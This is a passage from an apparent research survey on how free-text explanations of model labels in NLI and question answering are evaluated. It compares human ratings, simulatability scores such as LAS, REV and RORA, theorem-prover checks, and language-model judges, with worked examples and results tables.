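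Ye and Durrett did not score factuality on e-SNLI, because many of the explanations rely on common sense that can't be checked against the input. They did score it on a task that asks simple questions about made-up people, such as who hangs out with a student, where a program can check the explanations. When InstructGPT gave its answer before its explanation, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual.

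In a harder question-answering task, the text said that one manga series had 24 volumes and another had 64. When asked about the first series, InstructGPT falsely explained that it had 64 chapters and answered "64", which follows from that explanation.

### Supporting a label without adding a reason

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 label MultiNLI pairs and explain its labels, allowing more than one label per pair. Most of the pairs were chosen because people had disagreed about the label. One of the researchers judged 138 explanations of 35 pairs. About 80% supported their label, but only about 60% also gave a plausible account of what the sentences meant. More than 60% merely restated the premise or hypothesis, and fewer than 11% added new information.

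Explanations for the contradiction label failed most often. Only 67.8% supported the label, compared with 88.2% for the other two labels. In one pair, the premise is that a temple to Jupiter stood on a site in Roman times and the church of Saint-Etienne followed in the fourth century. The hypothesis is that the church had a temple to Jupiter and performed rituals in Roman times. The model labeled the pair a contradiction, with the explanation that this "may or may not have been true" but wasn't stated in the text. The explanation is plausible and gives a reason to reject entailment, but it supports neutral, not contradiction.

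Such judgements are hard to make consistently. Another explanation for "contradiction" was that the size of a pundit's following was unknown. That also sounds like a case for "neutral", yet the researcher marked it as supporting the label. Because only one person rated the explanations, we can't estimate how often a second rater would have disagreed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that several raters would have been better.

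### What happens to the wrong labels

Ye and Durrett included explanations of wrong labels, as did Jiang and colleagues. Most of the other studies scored only items that the model had labelled correctly. Camburu and colleagues, Kayser and colleagues, Marasović and colleagues, and Yordanov and colleagues did this because they reasoned that nothing can correctly justify a wrong label. The SICK-E and MultiNLI results also cover only correctly labelled items.

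The failures behind the 34.68% do not include the example of the hooded men, where the model made a true statement about standing in a street, because the model's label was wrong. Yet a true explanation does the most harm when it leads a reader to accept a wrong label.

Leaving out wrong labels probably raises the average too. For *ZARA* (2023), raters judged 350 explanations drawn from both correct and incorrect model predictions, and a plausible explanation was a strong sign that the label was correct.

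Scoring only the explanations of correct labels can also change which model looks better. On e-SNLI, GPT-3's explanations scored slightly higher than those of the three-billion-parameter T5 (42.4 and 41.6), but T5 labelled 87.4% of pairs correctly and GPT-3 only 65.4%. If every explanation of a wrong label counted as zero, T5 would lead by about 36 to 28. These figures are rough because the raters saw equal numbers of pairs for each label. Kayser and colleagues report a combined score of this kind alongside the ordinary one. On their image version of e-SNLI, the best model's ordinary score is 68.9 and its combined score is 54.8.

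A combined score, though, measures how often a model gives both a correct label and a good reason, not how often the reason fails to support the label. A persuasive explanation of a wrong label scores the same as gibberish.

### Ratings of newer models

All of these models are several generations old, and more recent ones write much more fluently, which may make raters more generous. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), six people rated explanations of whether rumours were true, some written by ChatGPT and some by human experts. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT's explanations scored about the same as the experts' for soundness (3.67 and 3.63) but higher for persuasiveness (4.12 and 3.67). The comparison covered only ten claims, but it suggests that readers may find explanations more convincing than the reasons in them justify.

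*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that handle both images and text: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each model saw a few labelled photographs from two to four classes, such as flower species or pet breeds, then classified a new photograph and explained its choice. When the explanations were in free text, the models averaged about 94% accuracy.

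A language model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, scored about 1,150 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on nine scales. They averaged 4.84 for logical coherence and 4.46 for freedom from hallucination, but only 3.69 for what the paper calls local discriminativeness, meaning how well they point to features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. So the explanations mostly matched the photograph but were weaker at showing why the chosen label fit better than another. For example, mentioning a cat's pointed ears does little to distinguish two breeds that both have them.

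Across all the kinds of explanation tested, discriminativeness fell from 3.86 with two classes to 3.40 with four. This may be because a feature that separates a flower from one alternative does not always separate it from three. No other scale fell significantly.

To check the automatic scores, three researchers rated 192 explanations, with two raters for each. GPT-5-thinking-mini's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on discriminativeness (a correlation of 0.66) but less well on hallucination (0.38). The absolute scores are less certain. On discriminativeness, the model's scores differed from the human average by 0.87 points, and a second judge, built on a Qwen model, scored about 0.4 points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini. Readers also can't tell from an average of 3.69 how many explanations failed to support their labels.

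These results can't be compared with the earlier ones to show how much models have improved, because the studies used different measures. Camburu and colleagues counted required arguments, Ye and Durrett asked whether the explanation led to the prediction, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues scored distinguishing features in photographs. The explanations have changed too. In the comparison for *EVADE*, people's explanations averaged about 14 words, and the language models generally wrote much longer ones. A longer explanation has more room for a good reason, but also for true, irrelevant statements that can obscure it.

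The rating method makes a large difference even when the explanations come from the same dataset. Camburu and colleagues found that about 90% of the human explanations in e-SNLI were correct. When Marasović and colleagues asked crowd workers whether such explanations justified the answer, the average score was 77. The samples differed, but people wrote the explanations in both cases, so differences in model quality can't explain the 13-point gap.

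## Can a predictor measure what an explanation adds?

People's ratings of explanations depend heavily on the question they are asked, so some researchers instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict the label. If a reason bears on the label, someone who sees the input and the reason should predict it better than someone who sees only the input. The predictor, called a simulator, is usually a language model because people are slow and expensive. It takes the place of Salmon's reader, who has not yet connected the facts to the outcome.

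Suppose a simulator predicts "neutral" when given only the truck pair. If it switches to "entailment" when also given the explanation that people who lean over a vehicle usually rest against it, the explanation has added something. The explanation "The man is wearing an orange vest" should leave the prediction unchanged.

Write x for the input, e for the explanation and ŷ for the label that the model chose. Let 1[ŷ | x, e] be 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ from the input and the explanation, and 0 if it doesn't. The gain from the explanation is

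1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x].

An explanation can score well on this measure just by containing a cue to the label. "The premise implies that the man is touching a truck" gives no reason, but it would lead the simulator to predict "entailment" at least as reliably as the sentence about leaning. Camburu and colleagues' network could recover the label from 96.83% of human explanations in e-SNLI, so a gain on that dataset could come from the reason, the cue or both.

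### Sorting explanations by leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that tries to control for cues. Their simulator was the language model T5-Base, which they trained to predict another model's labels. During training they randomly hid the input or the explanation, so that the same simulator could make three predictions for each item:

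1. from the input and the explanation
2. from the input alone
3. from the explanation alone

If the third prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS averages the gain separately for the n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking explanations, then averages the two results:

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ over leaking items of (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x])

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ over non-leaking items of (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x])

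LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

By this test, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leaked, as did about 85% of those in CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Hase and colleagues don't treat leaking as a fault, since good explanations usually leak. They give leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight so that the larger group doesn't dominate the score. On e-SNLI, the roughly 300 human explanations that don't leak, in a test set of about 9,800, therefore determine half the score, and each counts about 32 times as much as one that leaks.

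The study compared human explanations with those of four T5 systems. Two systems used a separate network to generate explanations, and the other two used the same network for labels and explanations. One system of each kind conditioned its explanations on the label. LAS is given here in percentage points.

| Who wrote the explanations | Saw the label | Simulator accuracy, SNLI | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
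|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | 98.36% | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| Separate generator | Yes | 99.84% | 6.74 | 10.32 |
| Separate generator | No | 93.87% | 0.55 | 3.76 |
| Same network | Yes | 99.97% | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| Same network | No | 93.72% | −15.83 | −7.07 |

On CoS-E, the simulator was right 92.31% of the time with explanations from the network that saw its own label, and 90.11% of the time with human ones. The network's explanations therefore score higher than human ones on accuracy, but 16 points lower on LAS, the adjusted score. The lowest LAS, −15.83, came mostly from non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator.

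The scores are also unstable. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, the score of −15.83 changed to −5.55 and −4.66. Whether human explanations help at all also depends on which model is used as the simulator. When the researchers replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, human explanations on SNLI scored −1.09, with a margin of error of 2.69.

### Checking the simulator against people

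Three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. Their results correlated with T5's at 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked and at 0.29 for the gain on each item. The researchers could recover the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking. These missed leaks matter because the non-leaking group has half the weight.

Crowd workers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they explained why someone had picked the answer. The ratings did not follow LAS. On both datasets, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the label from the explanation alone. This may be because good reasons tend to reveal the label or because raters like explanations that repeat the answer, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

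LAS can score an explanation that only restates the label above one that gives a reason for it. In one e-SNLI pair, a man of the cloth puts a black substance on another man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The label is neutral, and the human explanation, "You can not infer they are at church," restates it. That explanation scored +1, the highest possible, with both T5 and the human simulator. In another pair, the premise mentions a girl running and the hypothesis mentions a boy. The explanation "A girl is not a boy" names a real difference between the sentences but scored 0 because it did not change whether the simulator was right.

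LAS can also reward a persuasive explanation for a wrong label, since the simulator has to predict the model's answer, not the correct one. In the example of the hooded men, a simulator that took the camera into account would probably predict "entailment". Adding the sentence about the street might then change its prediction to "neutral", the model's answer, which would earn the explanation +1. The sentence would help someone predict the model's answer, but that doesn't mean it justifies the answer.

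### Ten empty templates

Sorting explanations by leakage doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model explains ten labels with templates such as "It cannot be inferred that H", where H is the whole hypothesis, and the simulator can recover the label from eight of the explanations.

| Group | Templates | Right from input alone | Right from input and template | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.25 |
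| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

LAS is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125, or 12.5 points, although none of the templates gives a reason. Without the sorting, the gain would be 2 more right answers in 10, or 20 points, so the adjustment reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it.

Every template in the leaking group contains a cue, but the simulator gets that cue in only one of the two predictions that LAS compares, because the input alone doesn't contain it. The cue can therefore account for the whole gain of 0.25. To isolate the effect of the reason, the simulator would need the cue for both predictions and the reason for only one.

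If all ten templates leaked, n₀ would be zero and LAS would be undefined, because computing LAS₀ would mean dividing by zero. Using LAS₁ alone would restore the full reward for the cue. This is a practical problem on a dataset where 97% of human explanations leak.

### A game that penalises restating the answer

Hase and colleagues also tried to train models to explain without giving the label away. One model chose a label and explained it, and a simulator tried to predict that label. The two trained together. In one version, the reward for an explanation was

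r = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e),

where p is the probability that the simulator gives to the model's label. The explanation gains from making the label predictable alongside the input and loses from making it predictable alone.

With α at 0.8, the value used in this version, an explanation that makes the label certain both with and without the input scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For the two embracing women who may not be sisters, the explanation "Friends embrace too" scores about 0.73 if it makes "neutral" certain when the simulator has the pair but leaves its probability at one in three otherwise. The game therefore slightly favours a reason that needs its input.

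It had little effect. This version was unstable in training. A second version, which used approximate gradients, cut leakage on CoS-E from 85.58% to 75.21% for one model. LAS rose in three of this version's four comparisons, but the only statistically significant change was an improvement from −15.83 to −10.08 on SNLI. The penalty also applies to good reasons that reveal the label, such as the one about race tracks and yards. The researchers acknowledge that two models trained together may converge on wording that helps the simulator but means little to a person.

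### Subtracting an empty explanation

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) changed the baseline to an empty explanation, b, which combines the input and the label in one sentence. For a premise about a dog running in the surf and the hypothesis that a dog is at the beach, b is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." To write b for NLI pairs, they filled in the template "premise implies / contradicts / is not related to hypothesis" and had a model paraphrase the result.

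They trained two evaluators to predict the label. One, g′, reads only b, while the other, g, reads b and the explanation r. The score for label y is

REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

If the label y has probability 0.5 given b alone and 0.9 given both b and r, REV is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means r did not change the label's probability, and a negative score means r made the label less likely. The ten templates should score close to zero because each is nearly a copy of b.

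Most of the tests used ECQA, another set of multiple-choice questions with explanations. On ECQA, LAS gave empty explanations high scores and REV gave them low ones. Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge explanations that people and three versions of a T5 model wrote for 230 questions. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the workers did, while LAS reversed two of the model versions.

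They also tested something close to true but irrelevant explanations. For each of 250 ECQA answers, they used a sentence that contained the answer, taken from a collection of general statements, as the explanation. These sentences scored 0.26 on average, compared with 1.14 for the human explanations of the same answers. For example, one question asks how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, and the answer is "bark". The sentence "Bark is covering", which is about trees, scored −4.37.

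Some of the scores behind this average are badly wrong. For a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the human explanation's 0.48. REV doesn't check whether an explanation is true. The average of 0.26 is also above zero, so many sentences chosen without regard to the question still counted as adding something.

On e-SNLI, REV was close to zero for every source of explanations. Human explanations scored 0.0752, and the three sets of generated explanations scored between 0.0047 and 0.0079. On ECQA, human explanations scored 0.7943. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to stock phrases in that dataset.

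The baseline may also be responsible. A sentence saying that the premise implies the hypothesis already reveals the label, so even a perfect explanation can add little. There was still some room for improvement, because human explanations gained about ten times as much as one generated set that explained the same correct labels against the same baseline. That difference may not come from the reasons themselves, since the evaluators had learned from human explanations and may work better with human wording.

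### Teaching the evaluator to ignore the cue

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, make this objection to REV's baseline and propose comparing the explanation with the input alone, after teaching the evaluator to ignore label cues. Their method has four steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from explanations alone. The researchers find the words it relies on most and treat them as cues, on the assumption that such a simple model can learn cues but not reasoning.
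2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, while the correct label stays the same.
3. An evaluator, Φ, learns to predict the correct label from the input and all these versions of the explanation. A penalty discourages it from relying on anything that works in one version but not in the others.
4. A second evaluator, Θ, learns from the input alone.

The score is the average, over the original test explanations, of

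log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x).

The researchers' main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written reasons for that question were that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. The researchers compared these facts with three alternatives: the facts plus "The answer is True", the restatement "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", and the answer alone.

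| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without the steps against cues | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. A good measure should give the first two columns about the same score and the last two almost zero, and RORA comes closest to this. Without RORA's protection against cues, the bare answer scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 difference between a coin toss and certainty. LAS scores the restatement more than five times as high as the facts, and it is undefined when every explanation leaks the label.

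RORA still gave the bare answer a third of the score it gave the facts. With a larger evaluator, DeBERTa, RORA separated the two much more clearly, scoring the bare answer 0.024 and the facts 0.381. On explanations that four language models had written for 229 questions, RORA's scores also correlated better with human ratings, at 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 is still too weak for judging single explanations.

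The main difficulty is that the same word can be both a cue and part of the reason. One explanation in the paper for why dessert can contain vegetables is that carrot cake is made with carrots and carrots are a vegetable. The version rewritten to fit the answer "no" is that carrot cake isn't made with carrots and carrots aren't a vegetable. An evaluator that learned to ignore this change would be ignoring whether the facts support the answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that cues and content are hard to separate, and that RORA doesn't check facts.

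RORA reports tests only on question answering. NLI would be a harder test because so many of its good reasons depend on the word "not". RORA's artificial explanations also either gave reasons or gave away the answer, so none resembled the orange vest, a true detail that does neither.

### When the predictor already knows the label

LAS, REV and RORA all fail in the same way when the baseline prediction is already right. If the simulator labels the truck pair correctly from the input, the gain in LAS can't be more than 1 − 1 = 0. For the logarithmic scores, REV and RORA, an explanation can add at most −log p(y), where p(y) is the baseline's probability for the label. This limit is 0.69 when p(y) is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. A complete reason for the truck pair would then score about the same as the remark about the vest, so a low score can't show that an explanation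 is irrelevant.

Stronger simulators make this more common. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied four language models as simulators, including Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The text classifiers they simulated sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and comments by emotion, among other tasks. Each simulator read examples of a classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts without explanations. The explanations were free text, scores for individual words, or lists of words standing for concepts inside the classifier.

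The classifier had mislabeled half the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. But with only a description of the task and the class names, Qwen scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors there without seeing any of its decisions. Explanations added little for three of the four simulators and tended to lower the scores of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

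The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. One method explained how a classifier recognised dentists by listing words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for the class. Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both averaged 0.712 in a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, though they don't claim that the explanations went unused. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

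Hiding what the labels mean, by calling them "Class 0" and "Class 1", prevents the simulator from solving the task without learning what the classes are, but this remedy also makes leakage more valuable. When the researchers tried it, the best explanation was the name of the class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. That explanation beat every real method, though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

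These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Today's strongest models are far more capable, so they should predict the answer from the input alone even more often on a dataset like SNLI. Some can also distinguish an explanation's information from its fluency. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5 mini as the predictor and found that fluent rewriting of a model's evidence gave only very small gains, while plain template sentences helped much more.

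Another option is to divide the gain by the room that the baseline leaves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Normalised gain divides the improvement in a predictor's accuracy by the room left for improvement. An increase from 90% to 92% therefore counts the same as one from 60% to 68%, because each removes a fifth of the errors. When predictors had to predict how 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, would answer slightly changed inputs, the models' explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the available room. But dividing by a small number magnifies chance differences, as Mayne and colleagues warn. If a predictor is right on 98 of 100 items without explanations, one more right answer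 raises the normalised gain by 50 percentage points, and if it is already right on all 100, the gain is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Researchers can also choose a reader that doesn't know the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two small models (1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters) growing portions of the reasoning that 12 stronger models had written on math, science and logic problems, and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. To check for leaked answers, the researchers repeated the test using only the portions before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking of the 12 models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems (81%), but its reasoning ranked 11th in usefulness to the small models.

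This leaves room for an explanation to help, and the two small readers produced largely the same ranking. But label explanations are much shorter than these chains of reasoning and often reveal the label in their only sentence, so there may be no useful text before the label is revealed. A weak reader can also miss a good reason. "Friends embrace too" helps only if the reader infers that the women might be friends instead of sisters, while "It cannot be inferred that they are sisters" requires no such step.

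## Can a logic checker or a language model judge whether a reason supports its label?

Tests based on predictors are not very informative when the predictor can already determine the label. Other tests evaluate the explanation directly. A logic checker tests whether the hypothesis follows from the premise and the explanation together. A language model judge answers a question about the explanation, much as a human rater would.

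### Explanations as arguments

In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) tested human-written explanations by hand. They treated the premise and explanation as the premises of an argument and the hypothesis as its conclusion. They translated each argument into first-order logic, a formal language with exact versions of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and two annotators sorted the arguments into five classes. The samples came from the entailment pairs of e-SNLI and from QASC and WorldTree, two sets of multiple-choice science questions with longer explanations.

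| Class | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise is needed | 31.37% | 17.65% | 12.24% |
| Valid, but some premises are not needed | 31.37% | 7.84% | 26.53% |
| Invalid, but one plausible premise would repair it | 17.65% | 21.57% | 38.78% |
| Logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 9.80% | 17.65% | 6.12% |
| No discernible argument | 9.80% | 35.29% | 16.33% |

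More than a third of the e-SNLI explanations were invalid, although their writers knew the correct label. These figures are rough, because the annotators chose the same class for only 75% of the e-SNLI examples they both saw, and the percentages fit a sample of 51 pairs better than the 100 the paper describes.

The second class includes explanations that the argument does not need. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, and the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head. The explanation was "People are bandaging an injured head wound." The hypothesis already follows from the premise, so the argument would be valid with this explanation, with any other true sentence, or with no explanation.

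The third class depends on how charitable the annotators are. One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation includes the facts that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. To make the answer follow, Valentino and colleagues read the second fact as "affects only acquired characteristics" and added a premise linking changes in the environment to the environment itself. A stricter reader could have called the argument a logical error.

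They also looked for explanations that fail to rule out rival answers. In 49.02% of the QASC questions and 26.53% of the WorldTree questions, more than one answer was plausible and the explanation gave no grounds for choosing between them. For example, the expected answer to a question about what plants require for reproduction is "animals", and the explanation is that plants need seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds. This gives no reason to reject "energy", "nutrients" or "sunlight", which were also options.

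### Leaving the proof to a machine

Translating sentences into logic by hand takes time and training. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) present Explanation-Refiner, a four-step system that gives this job to a language model and a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs. In one example, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background, the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument."

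1. The language model translates all three sentences into formulas. The explanation becomes ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)), or "for anything, if it is a violin, it is an instrument".
2. The language model drafts a proof. The woman is playing a violin, a violin is an instrument, so she is playing an instrument.
3. The prover, Isabelle/HOL, checks each step.
4. If a step fails, the language model sees which one and rewrites the explanation. The system allows up to ten rounds.

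With GPT-4 as the language model, 36% of the original e-SNLI explanations passed, and 84% passed after some were rewritten.

Even the first figure reflects faults in both the explanations and their translation. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) compared Explanation-Refiner with an improved system, Faithful-Refiner, on 100 e-SNLI examples. Depending on the language model, the older system passed between 13% and 31% of the original explanations, and the newer one between 32% and 41%. Both systems were given the same explanations, so the differences must come from the translation and the search for a proof. Valentino and colleagues had earlier checked a set of e-SNLI explanations by hand and found about 63% valid.

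A prover can also reject a reason that most people would accept. In another pair, a man and a woman sit on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that people are outside. The prover rejected the explanation "A man and woman are at the park" because the formulas did not include the fact that someone at a park is outside.

Reasons that hold only most of the time are a harder problem. "People who lean over a truck usually rest against it" is a good reason for the truck pair's label, but in first-order logic "usually" doesn't prove anything about this man. "Everyone who leans over a truck touches it" would complete the proof, but it is false. A system that rewrites explanations until they pass could therefore turn a sound generalisation into a false rule. People who checked the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had refined found false statements in about 2% of those for QASC and in none of those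 for e-SNLI or WorldTree. The false statements were usually overgeneralisations, such as "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is wrong about snakes.

The prover cannot catch such errors because it takes every rule it receives as true, so a proof can succeed even when the formulas misstate the facts. Faithful-Refiner has the language model check words like "all" and "some" in the formulas against world knowledge. When Quan and colleagues removed this check, DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate on e-SNLI barely changed (95% to 96%), but the rate of such errors that people found in its formulas rose by 6 percentage points.

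### A true premise with nothing to do

In classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. If "A violin is an instrument" proves the hypothesis, then "A violin is an instrument, and turquoise is a colour" proves it too. To find the idle part, a checker also has to test whether the proof fails without it. Write p for the premise, h for the hypothesis, E for the set of facts in the explanation and ⊨ for "entails". The explanation passes if

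p ∪ E ⊨ h,

and if, for every fact f in E,

p ∪ (E without f) ⊭ h.

The remark about turquoise fails the second condition. So does every explanation of the head wound pair, because the hypothesis follows from the premise alone.

The table applies the simplest version of the test to the violin pair, removing the whole explanation at once.

| Explanation | Proof with it | Proof without it | Contradicts the premise |
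|---|---|---|---|
| "A violin is an instrument." | Yes | No | No |
| "Turquoise is a colour." | No | No | No |
| "A violin is an instrument, and turquoise is a colour." | Yes | No | No |
| "Every violin that a smiling woman plays is an instrument." | Yes | No | No |
| "No woman is smiling." | Yes | No | Yes |

The last explanation "proves" the hypothesis because anything follows from a contradiction. Faithful-Refiner tests for contradictions by replacing the hypothesis with "False". If the prover can prove "False", the formulas contradict one another.

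The first, third and fourth explanations get the same results. Removing one fact at a time shows that the proof doesn't need the turquoise in the third, but the fourth still passes. The fourth explanation is true, and the proof uses it and fails without it, yet the smile is as irrelevant to violins being instruments as the spell is to salt dissolving. Rejecting it would require knowing that violins are instruments whoever plays them, a fact about the world that the proof doesn't contain.

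Like the change test, removing facts one at a time fails when an explanation gives two good reasons. Removing either reason leaves the other to support the label, so both look unnecessary. Faithful-Refiner avoids this by finding a proof and keeping only the explanation sentences that the proof uses, but it can keep a sentence that another proof would not need.

These logical tests count an explanation as valid if it makes the hypothesis follow, so they apply to entailment. For contradiction, a checker could try to prove that the hypothesis is false. Neutral is much harder, because it requires showing that neither the hypothesis nor its opposite follows. A prover reaches that result whenever it lacks the necessary common knowledge. Without the fact that violins are instruments, the violin pair would look neutral, and a remark about turquoise would seem to support the label. The same would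 happen with the hooded men without a rule connecting cameras with posing. Models also write "just because … doesn't mean …" most often for neutral pairs, so logic helps least with the stock phrase that started this inquiry.

### A model that marks its own explanations

A language model can judge an explanation without translating it into logic, and it can accept a reason that only usually holds. In *EVADE*, four models explained nearly every possible label for 500 pairs, even though the prompt let them decline. They then scored their own explanations from 0 to 1. If every explanation for a label scored below a chosen threshold, the researchers treated the label as an error. They based this procedure on VariErr, an earlier study of the same pairs in which four experts explained their labels and later judged whether their own explanations were valid.

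The models scored each explanation in three settings: alone, beside their other explanations of the same pair, and beside the explanations of all four models.

| Judge | Alone | Beside its own others | Beside all four models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

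Each model scored the same explanations in every setting, so the drop comes from showing it the alternatives. A model given only one explanation can score it as convincing because the prompt contains no argument for another label. But prompt length may also have contributed to the drop in the smaller models, since the last setting included about 42 explanations in one prompt.

Agreement with the experts was limited. After the second round, the experts upheld an average of 1.50 labels per pair, while the models had explained about three, so accepting every label would be right about half the time. Raising the threshold generally made the larger models' accepted labels more accurate, but above about 0.7 they rejected many labels that the experts had upheld. With thresholds chosen to balance these errors, the larger Llama model still upheld 2.82 labels per pair when it saw each explanation alone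 and 2.33 when it saw everyone's explanations. Some pairs in this dataset have more than one defensible label, but the experts rarely found all three defensible.

The scores were more useful for ranking. Of the 100 labels that the larger Llama model scored lowest when shown all the explanations, 31 were ones the experts had taken back. A random ranking would find about 15, and an existing method that tracks how a classifier learns each example found about 24. However, the 31 were only a quarter of the experts' errors, and the smaller models did little better than chance.

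The researchers also used the models' judgements to remove suspect labels from the experts' first-round annotations, then trained the classifier RoBERTa on the rest. With the larger Llama model as judge and all the explanations in view, RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.676, compared with 0.625 when they removed nothing and 0.613 when they removed the labels that the experts themselves had later rejected. However, RoBERTa's predictions matched the distribution of 100 people's labels slightly better when nothing was removed than when the model's judgements were used. These results concern the quality of the labels, and a judge can help to clean a dataset even if it can't reliably tell a good reason from a stock phrase.

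### Judging one claim at a time

One score for a whole explanation can hide an idle sentence among good ones. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, therefore score each claim separately. Their benchmark covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, such as identifying a supernova from its changing brightness or predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis. The judge is GPT-5-mini, and it works in four steps:

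1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It discards a claim unless the input supports it and it directly explains the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims under a list of expert criteria for the task. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. Each group gets 1 for a complete match with its criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.
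4. Each claim takes the highest score among its groups, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims. Discarded claims count as 0.

Suppose an explanation makes five claims, of which three match completely, one matches partially and one is discarded. It scores (3 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.7. If the model adds a true remark that explains nothing, the score falls to 3.5/6, or 0.58. A logic checker that tests only validity would ignore the remark.

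On average, 76.8% of claims passed the second step. The rest included claims that the input didn't support and claims that didn't explain the prediction, so the figure can't show how many were true but irrelevant.

Havaldar and colleagues needed several attempts to write the instructions for that step. When the prompt described relevant claims in vague terms such as "important", "useful" or "related", the judge was inconsistent and often kept claims that only described the input or restated the prediction. It became more consistent when they replaced these words with the two explicit conditions, added varied examples and asked for a reason with each decision. They don't report how much each change helped. Human raters had a similar problem, as their answers also depended on the question.

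In January 2026, the researchers tested six models. The table shows the models' results on two tasks when the prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation.

| Model | Supernova: explanation score | Supernova: accuracy | Sepsis: explanation score | Sepsis: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.845 | 23.6% | 0.425 | 62.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.891 | 19.1% | 0.410 | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.781 | 8.2% | 0.376 | 61.8% |
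| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.630 | 3.6% | 0.355 | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.715 | 22.7% | 0.511 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.668 | 8.2% | 0.562 | 58.8% |

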